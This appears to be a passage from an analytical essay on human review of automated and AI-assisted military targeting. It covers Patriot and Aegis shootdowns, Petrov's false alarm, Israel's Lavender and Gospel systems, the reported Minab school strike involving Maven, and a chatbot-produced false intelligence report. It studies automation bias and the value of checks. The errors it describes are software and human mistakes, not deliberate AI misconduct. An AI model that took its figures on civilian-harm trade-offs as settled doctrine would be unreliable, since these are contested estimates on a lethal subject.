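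The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for this war. It would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. With so few real threats, even a very rare error matters. If a system led its crews to fire on one friendly flight in 20,500, it would hit two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, as Patriot did.

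### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system then could not fire a missile until someone made a launcher ready, which turned a veto back into something like consent.

On 2 April the system showed a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker picked up a United States Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

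On this account, nobody knowingly approved the launch. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. So a safeguard that depends on a person's approval can fail if the person doesn't realise which action counts as approval.

Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, their matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch. That would be a plain commission error, made worse because the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. A second battery with the same kind of radar and software is a useful check only if it is unlikely to make the same mistake.

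An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. Investigators who already know that a track was false can easily pick out the signs, but the officer had to find them among everything else on the screen. Central Command eventually decided against any punishment.

The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, then barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. It was close to the broadest kind of halt, which suspends the whole system. No more ballistic missiles came, so the order did no harm. If one had hit a camp while the crew waited for permission, investigators would have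 had to explain a failure to fire at a real threat.

### The airliner and USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, tracked the aircraft as it approached. About seven minutes after detecting it, the Vincennes shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

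The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony and found large differences.

| At about the time of launch | What the system recorded | What members of the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
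| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| IFF code | One that civilian aircraft also use | Earlier, a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The F-14 identification came from a sailor who read the military code on a separate IFF device. An operator had to change that device's range setting by hand to follow an aircraft. The device may still have been set to the airfield, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. An operator also briefly called up the airliner's old track number, which may explain the speed error. The system had given the airliner a new number, and the old one by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots.

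The altitude error is stranger. A petty officer who was sure that the aircraft was an F-14 kept announcing that it was descending, although his console must have shown it climbing. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people reject information that does not fit what they expect. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without looking at his own console. He explained that they came from people he had worked with and considered reliable: "I had no reason to doubt them."

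The adviser deferred to colleagues rather than to the system. More deference to the system would probably have helped. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's information.

The evidence supports only "probably". Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the Department of Defense states that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people had to make that judgement. A climb fits an airliner better than an attack, but does not rule an attack out. The inquiry's senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it settled the decision.

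The case is better evidence about time pressure. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. Once the aircraft came within ten miles, he had less than a minute. The navy had also recently seen the danger of delay. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier, and the navy had since told captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

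Yet the adviser could have made the decisive check in a second or two by glancing at the console directly in front of him. The shortage of time seems to have mattered because the gun battle and the shouting took up people's attention, not because it made the check impossible. A rule that gave the adviser another thirty seconds might have changed nothing.

Rogers had already held off when his adviser asked to fire at twenty miles, because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm a fighter. False reports of a rapid descent reached him during the delay, so waiting left him with worse information. Other checks misled the crew too. An operator consulted the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The ship radioed repeated warnings, which the airliner did not answer. Under the decision rule for checking, these checks had little chance of catching the error.

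The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless. He noted its altitude of 11,000 feet, the absence of fighter radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the behaviour of earlier flights. A person could therefore reach the right answer in the time available, but a mistake was less dangerous for him because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

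Kahn and colleagues point out that the Navy had trained Aegis crews to rely on human judgement and warned them that parts of the system could fail. The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the machine. Both policies ended in disaster at least once. Telling crews to trust the machine less would have helped a Patriot crew in 2003, but it would have been useless or harmful on the Vincennes.

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. Both airmen in the downed jet survived. In a summary reproduced in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which presumably means colleagues willing to challenge a mistake. The summary omits what the ship's displays showed,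 so the case isn't evidence for or against deference to machines. The Vincennes did have some backup. An officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, but the engagement went on.

### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, recounts that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and that the country was on alert for retaliation. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors what the warning meant. Oko soon reported four more missiles. Petrov correctly called it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

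Petrov later gave several reasons: an American first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles rather than five, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he distrusted Oko, which was new. He still put his chance of being right at no better than 50%.

Halting was easier for him than for the Patriot crew. He had minutes to think, and radar could later check the satellites' report independently. The signal was also implausible, because five missiles made no sense as the start of a nuclear war. The other crews saw what they expected to see, a missile flying at a Patriot radar or a fighter approaching a ship in the middle of a battle. The premise that wrong recommendations look much like right ones did not hold in his case.

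The stakes also favoured a check, because Petrov estimated that the warning was as likely to be false as true. A few minutes' delay would have left Soviet leaders less time to respond to an attack, but confirming a false warning could have helped to start a nuclear war.

Petrov's success makes his decision look more obvious than it was. He rejected the warning instead of holding it for checking. If he really thought the odds were even, reporting the launches as unconfirmed might have been the sounder policy, since it would have kept both possibilities open. But frightened superiors might have ignored the qualification. Nobody can know whether they would have retaliated, because they would also have had to decide what to make of radars that showed no missiles.

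### What the inquiries leave out

| Case | Time available | If nobody acted | Was the machine right? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute, or under ten seconds | Disputed: depends on the mode | No, it classified an aircraft as a missile | Accepted the classification and fired |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Very short | No launch while the launchers were on standby | No, it reported a false missile | Made the launchers ready, or ordered the launch |
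| Flight 655, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds, with under a minute at the end | No launch | Yes about altitude and speed; it did not identify the aircraft's type | Misreported the data and fired |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | No confirmed warning from Petrov | No, it reported launches that had not happened | Rejected the warning |

Inquiries are the best evidence of how such failures happen. An experiment can count how many people followed wrong advice, but it would probably not have revealed that an order to get ready could fire a missile, or that an adviser would believe a shouting colleague rather than the screen. The Vincennes tapes also showed that some of the crew's memories were wrong. Verdicts about blame deserve more caution than the recorded data, because the armed forces were largely investigating themselves. Crowe, for example, assigned the principal responsibility for the Vincennes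 case to Iran.

Inquiries can't show how often operators confirm too readily. Investigators study disasters and historians write about famous escapes, but hardly anyone records a false alarm that disappeared after the crew waited ten seconds. The public record would contain the same two shootdowns whether Patriot crews in 2003 received only two false alarms and fired both times, or received 200 and held fire in 198. In the first case they would have caught none of the system's errors, and in the second they would have caught 99%.

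The true number could be anywhere in that range or beyond it. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft during the war, but its public summary gives no count of the false alarms that crews rejected. Hawley mentions anecdotes of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War. The opposite mistake, rejecting a real threat, also goes unrecorded if the missile misses.

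Tests could supply the missing figures, because the testers know the true identity of every track. In a later test of revised Patriot software, Hawley found that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", but gave no rate. *Meaning-less Human Control*, which catalogues 28 air-defence systems, notes that defence ministries and manufacturers are unlikely to publish failed tests.

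These systems also differ from the software that now proposes targets. Patriot in 2003 followed rules that engineers had written, as Talbert points out, and Aegis and Oko also predate machine learning. The British board could therefore examine Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile and conclude that they were too broad. A system that has learned from examples may contain no such rule for investigators to examine, and operators may find its errors harder to anticipate. The human failures in these cases, such as training operators to trust the system and leaving reports unchecked, do not depend on how the software works.

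## Reports on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Unlike Patriot, the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel use machine learning. Israel relied on them heavily after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. Almost all public information about how officers reviewed the systems' output comes from anonymous Israeli soldiers and the military's replies to them. The soldiers and the military agree that the software sped up the search for targets, but disagree about how carefully anyone checked the results.

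### What Lavender and Gospel produce

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, describes software trained on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software looks for the same characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. A later Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, reports that a person's score could rise if, for example, they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed phone numbers.

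Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes places to strike. These include tunnels and rocket sites, but also private homes where suspected militants live, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023). Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

By the officers' account, a strike on a suspected junior militant passed through several stages.

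| Stage | What the software did | What a person did |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Lavender scored the suspect | An officer confirmed the name; how carefully is disputed |
| Location | Linked the suspect to a house and sent an alert when he came home | An officer entered the name for tracking, then marked the house for bombing |
| Civilian harm | Helped to estimate how many people were inside | An officer compared the estimate with the permitted limit |
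| Strike | | A commander decided whether to bomb |

One of Abraham's sources said he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system in a single day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen.

### Twenty seconds, one in ten, and a male voice

Abraham's investigation relies on accounts from six intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Its best-known figure comes from one of them, a senior officer called B., who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He used that time to check that the suspect was male, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. If the suspect was male, B. could approve the strike, subject to a separate examination of civilian harm. The 20 seconds therefore covers only identification, though people often quote it as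 the time spent on the whole decision.

The error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the underlying intelligence. Officers therefore knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong, and checking that a target was male could not detect a man marked by mistake. B. said the most common error was one such case, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

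These officers could describe what they did and what their superiors told them, but were less likely to know what happened in other units or how often the wrong person died. Their accounts also conflict over dates. Another of the six, E., said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an authorisation that came two weeks into the war.

Abraham told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, in its article *+972 and Local Call* that his sources include whistleblowers and people who speak openly because they think everything done in the war was justified. A coordinated smear is less likely because some of the people who described the loose checks saw nothing wrong with them. The Guardian's article making the same claims is not independent confirmation, since +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

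### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in an April 2024 reply to the Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also said its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently.

The first denial is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that the system estimates how likely a person is to be a militant. Abraham also obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the military's data science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. The speaker said that officers rank the results and set a threshold.

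The second denial is about what the rules required, while the officers described what people did, so both could be true. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped vet, approve or carry out strikes. At least eight officers said the amount of verification varied between units. Some officers confirmed a suspect only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough.

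The IDF (2025) replied that it was unaware of such cases, which would breach its protocols. It added that the three officers might not have known about later checks by commanders. That is possible, because an officer who identifies suspects may never learn why a strike is cancelled. But the IDF didn't say how many names those commanders rejected.

### What the Washington Post article supports

Kahn and colleagues base their doubts about the seconds-long reviews on Dwoskin's investigation for the Post. They write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted.

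The article gives some support to their account of how long vetting took. It describes a target centre with about 300 soldiers working around the clock, where vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. Even three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s check. However, the range may not cover the same step, and it does not show whether most cases took closer to three minutes or to five hours.

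The same article also supports +972's reporting. Before the war, a Lavender prediction had to be validated by two pieces of human-derived intelligence. Two people said the military cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender at all, and another person recalled times when the only check was that the target was male. The article therefore shows that very short reviews were not universal, but it does not rule them out, and it does not say how long the male-only check took.

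The article Kahn and colleagues cite also doesn't mention accepted confidence levels. The best evidence for that part of their reading is in the +972 investigation they doubt, where B. described officers moving the threshold up and down. They may be right that policy mattered more than haste, but the article doesn't establish it.

### One thousand names

At an error rate of 10%, about 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and if officers confirm them all, forces will attack about 100 people who should not have been on the list. Suppose that 20 of those 100 are women. Checking that each target is male removes them, leaving 80 errors among 980 confirmed names, or about 8%. If the 10% already excluded women, the check removes no errors.

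The 10% error rate came from a sample of 300, so by chance alone the true rate could be between about 6.6% and 13.4%. A bigger problem is that the definition of an error is unclear. Abraham describes the sample as measuring affiliation with Hamas, but also writes that the remaining 10% were not in its military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government would count as correctly identified under the first definition but as an error under the second. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the system more likely to select civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

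The rate would also change with the threshold. Suppose the 20,000 people with the highest scores include 1,000 errors, and the next 10,000 include 2,000. The full list of 30,000 is 90% accurate, but one in five of the names added by lowering the threshold is an error. Careful checks would therefore do the most good among the added names.

Misidentified targets would still account for only some of the civilian deaths. One officer, A., gave the example of a house containing one militant and ten civilians. If all 1,000 strikes hit such houses, the 900 correct ones would kill 9,000 civilians and the 100 wrong ones 1,100, counting the misidentified man in each house. Perfect identification would prevent about 11% of those deaths. The rest would result from the decision to bomb militants at home with their families. Kingsley reports that an order on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk killing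 up to 20 civilians in each strike. The IDF denies giving a sweeping authorisation and says commanders had to judge every strike individually.

### Combat, demand or policy

The IDF's case for urgency is strongest for the first days of the war, when it was fighting militants inside Israel, rockets were falling on Israeli cities, and it feared further infiltration and a second front in the north. The IDF argues that it had to strike thousands of targets in a relatively short time, and concedes that in some phases officers lacked the time or resources for certain ways of estimating civilian harm.

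Most of the reported Lavender targets, however, were at home and not about to fire. Tracking software detected when they arrived, and B. recalled the air force bombing the marked houses at five in the morning. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In one case the gap was seven hours, and the bomb killed two women after the target had left. Delay evidently did have a drawback here, because people moved, but if a force can let seven hours pass before a strike, it usually has time to spend ten minutes checking a name.

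The decision rule shows how small the risk of losing the target would have to be. In A.'s example, count each civilian death as one unit, so that striking the wrong house loses 11. Read the limit of 20 as the value of killing a junior militant, an interpretation the IDF would reject. A correct strike then gains 20 − 10 = 10 units. If a check catches half of the errors and never rejects a real militant, it is worthwhile when

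0.10 × 0.5 × 11 > 0.90 × 10 × *q*

where *q* is the chance that the militant escapes for good because of the check. The answer is any *q* below about 6%. A man who sleeps at home most nights may well meet that condition, but one who is about to disappear into a tunnel would not. A lower value for the militant would make checking worthwhile at a higher risk of escape.

A shortage of reviewers could still force hasty checks when no single target is urgent, but the reported numbers make this doubtful as a general explanation. At 20 seconds each, three dozen checks take 12 minutes and eight dozen take 32, so B.'s shift must have included much other work. The IDF said that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. The target centre's 300 soldiers, working eight hours each, would supply 2,400 hours a day. If only a fifth of those hours went on vetting and analysts considered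 three candidates for every target struck, both of which are guesses, they would have had about 22 minutes per candidate. Some units outside the centre were much more stretched, but the IDF could choose where to put its analysts.

The evidence of pressure to produce targets is more direct. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, and five officers said that superiors encouraged many officers to propose a certain number of targets each day. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. A source in the military's target division had already told +972 Magazine that staff felt judged by how many targets they generated.

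Policy determined how much error the army would accept. One source said that the army treated mistakes "statistically", and another said that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. Intelligence units looking for senior leaders had more time to find a small number of targets. Senior commanders move and hide, so their reviews should have been the shortest if urgency had set the length. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, the fault lay in the human rules and not in malfunctioning machines. He also warned against jumping to conclusions without independent access to the systems.

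B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. This suggests that demand for targets helped to set the policy, because a commander who had settled on a tolerable error rate would have kept the threshold where it was and accepted fewer strikes.

Of the three explanations for a low override rate, the one in which the organisation leaves operators no real choice fits these accounts best. Lavender's users said they had to treat its decisions much like orders. An officer who obeys such an instruction checks as much as his superiors ask, so he is not showing automation bias. This explanation also removes the apparent conflict with the experiments in which Israeli personnel trusted human intelligence more than a machine's, since an officer who is sceptical of the machine can still follow the instruction.

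The other explanations have some support. Officers stopped making fuller checks after finding that Lavender was usually right. This may have seemed reasonable to them, even if the harm to civilians made it unreasonable. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added that the machine's coldness "made it easier", which resembles the moral buffer Cummings described. If the IDF is right that its rules always required an independent examination, the soldiers who skipped it were disobeying orders, and bias, poor training or local pressure could each explain why.

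Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. On that view, even a cursory approval that caught no errors was useful to the army. The officers' accounts are consistent with this argument, but they are better evidence of what reviewers did than of why the leadership wanted human review.

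### Records that could settle the dispute

Nobody has published figures on how often operators override recommendations from Lavender or Gospel. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports on AI-assisted targeting unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
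| The time spent on each review, with the unit, date and rank of the target | Whether 20-second checks were common, and whether they grew longer when fewer names were waiting |
| Every recommendation rejected, at which stage and for what reason | The override rate, and whether commanders caught what analysts missed |
| Lavender's threshold on each day, with the orders that set it | Whether commanders lowered it because targets ran short |
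| The true identity of the people attacked, established by investigators outside the targeting units | The error rate, and the share of errors that review caught |

The first three should exist if the software kept logs, but the fourth may not. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike afterwards. A military panel is examining hundreds of strikes, but if it chose them because of complaints, investigators can't use them to estimate an overall error rate. They would need a random sample that also included recommendations officers had rejected. A few hundred cases, about as many as the army reportedly checked before it approved Lavender's lists, would be enough for a rough estimate.

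## Reports from United States operations in 2026

The reports from American operations in 2026 are mainly about two mistakes that journalists have traced to their origins, whereas the Gaza reports mostly contain officers' descriptions of their routine. On 28 February, the first day of the war against Iran, American missiles hit a school that military records still listed as part of a naval base. That spring, armed personnel prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot, but officials called off the operation in time.

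### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using AI to speed up targeting. Google worked on it until 2018, when it pulled out after protests and the software company Palantir stepped in. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text in a single display. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the system can also suggest targets, help staff to rank them, and calculate the fuel and munitions for a strike. Staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging items on a screen, which takes minutes instead of hours or days.

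Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, summarises documents within the system. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly, whereas The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads United States Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, wrote in March, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

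The best-known measure of Maven's speed comes from the army's XVIII Airborne Corps. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's first trial, in 2020, had not gone especially well. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for it.

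The comparison counts staff and does not measure accuracy. Some of the saving probably comes from sending data directly to other software, so that nobody has to retype it, rather than from AI judgement. Cutting that work is harmless if the people who did it never looked at the targets. But some of the 2,000 may have noticed when a target looked odd, and a cell of 20 has fewer chances to do so. Large staffs do not guarantee accuracy either, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

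American forces struck about 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. The high tempo is therefore well supported, but no public source shows how much of it came from Maven and how much from years of planning.

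### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, in the southern Iranian city of Minab, stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The strike came at around 10:45 in the morning, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports. Other counts are higher. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

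The missiles were almost certainly American. The UN mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school. Just Security, which describes three strikes, says that the weapon was a Tomahawk and that no other country in the war is known to operate it. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

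News organisations also agree that the military's information was out of date. The school and the base had once shared a compound, but by 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. Images from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the yard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Yet Human Rights Watch (2026), citing The New York Times, notes that Central Command officers took the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. The agency had given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles, which may help explain why the record was so old.

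The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least one analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the targeting database.

Reports of what happened next rely on anonymous officials. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. The warnings appeared in the platform that staff used to prepare targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Xinhua's summary adds that Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets. Analysts therefore updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile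 threats first, and many less important targets still had old records when the war began.

People involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described a larger role for Maven to Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes, they said that the sites Maven recommended for the first day included the school, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, adds that the inquiry found compressed targeting timelines. The Pentagon had not published the inquiry by late October, so outsiders can't check these accounts against it.

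Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people instead. They described the base as a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance, and it had probably been on a list that the United States compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it could have compared satellite images or found the school online, where even Iranian business listings mentioned it.

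Despite their headlines, the two accounts are partly compatible. People could have left the record uncorrected, and Maven could then have recommended the site because of it. The accounts disagree on whether the recommendation made anyone less careful. Bloomberg's sources are better placed to judge this because they took part in the inquiry, while Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike and relied partly on how the process usually works. But participants may also have reasons to blame software rather than their superiors.

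In October the retired general David Petraeus said he thought AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision. That is probably right, since Maven needs a person's consent to act and nobody has reported that it launched a strike by itself. But the person could have consented without checking anything, which is the concern behind the argument that operators confirm too readily.

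### Where a halt could have worked

The reports point to four stages at which somebody could have kept the school off the strike list or held the strike.

| Stage | What would have exposed the mistake | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst notices the change in 2019 | Copying the note into the targeting database | More than six years |
| Warnings show that the intelligence is too old | Recent images, or an internet search | Unknown, but before the war began |
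| Maven recommends sites for the first day | Any evidence newer than the record | Short: Maven had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes |
| Reviewers look at the targets again | Comparing new images with old ones | One to two days, if they followed the usual practice |

The best opportunity to halt came when the warnings appeared. Commanders could have held the outdated targets and attacked the rest, without checking every target before the war. A building stays in place during a check, although the people and equipment at a naval base can leave. The United States and Israel also chose when to attack. Unlike a Patriot crew with a missile approaching, the commanders were short of time largely because of their own side's schedule.

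An invented calculation shows how small the risk of error could have been and still have justified the wait. Suppose one outdated target in 200 has become a crowded civilian building, that striking such a building kills 150 people, and that a recent image reveals the change nine times in ten. Checking then saves an average of

0.005 × 0.9 × 150 = 0.675 lives per target

Under the rule for checking, commanders should strike without the check only if delay would do more harm than about two deaths for every three correct targets. Delay might well do that much harm when the target is a missile launcher about to fire at American troops, but this seems very unlikely when it is an ordinary building on a naval base. So the analysts were sensible to update the most dangerous targets first, but it was a mistake to strike the others before anyone had updated them.

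Staff could have used a quick search to decide which sites needed a longer look, even if hundreds of targets carried the same warning as the school and commanders could not act on them all. At the earlier estimate of twenty minutes a target, 42 analysts could have gone through 1,000 targets in a day. A full update would take longer, perhaps much longer, so commanders might have had to strike fewer targets at first.

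Reviewers had less time once Maven had produced its recommendations, and studying the screen more closely might not have helped. A reviewer who checked Maven's recommendation against the official record would have found that both described the site as military. This agreement was no more reassuring than that of the two matching Patriot reports in 2003. Only evidence from elsewhere, such as the 2019 note or a new photograph, could have shown that the record was wrong.

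The final review could have provided that evidence. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally confirm targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for software to compare images if they notice an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone asked in this case. Without a recent image beside an old one, a reviewer would have had little reason to ask. Routinely running the comparison for every old record would have been more useful than relying on reviewers to request it when they became suspicious.

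Maven may have contributed to the strike on the school without misleading anyone. It made preparing target lists much faster, but nothing in the reports suggests that analysts could update old records as quickly. A slower process might not have reached a minor site on the first day, leaving more time to correct the record. But the school might still have been hit, since the site had been listed as military for years.

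CNN's account, in which senior commanders had already decided to proceed despite the warnings, best fits the explanation that the organisation leaves operators no real choice. Bloomberg's account suggests automation bias among the staff. Each explanation could apply to different people. But staff who never saw the warnings and did not know the record's age would have been badly informed rather than biased, and no public account establishes which staff knew about either.

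### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

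The additional public information looks like the most useful of these changes for a case like Minab, because it can contradict the official record. A program that reassessed only the old database would probably repeat the database's mistake. Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases, so a person must transfer what it finds. The process failed at this step in 2019, when an analyst spotted the change but the targeting record stayed the same.

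Commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they had in February, so more warnings would not necessarily have stopped them. The stricter procedures could help if they require somebody to resolve a warning before a strike, but it is unclear from the public descriptions whether a commander can still waive that step. Central Command has not released figures on how many targets the new checks have removed. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence could cause another such strike.

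### The Chinese ship

The other mistake became public in September, when Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war that spring, personnel across the American military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

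Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made the claim look like ordinary analysis.

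Officials halted the operation after they looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report and discovered the chatbot's mistake. CNN's sources did not explain what made the officials look again, and Keating notes that the details of the discovery remain unknown. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

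Checking was easier here than at Minab, which may explain the different outcome. Officials had one extraordinary claim to examine, whereas in the Minab case Central Command was preparing about 1,000 strikes. The claim also concerned a ship from a nuclear power, so a mistake could have had enormous consequences. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots is also slow enough that an aircraft can usually keep it in sight while somebody reads the manifest. Delay is more dangerous if the ship is about to enter a port where it can unload, but no report indicates that this one was.

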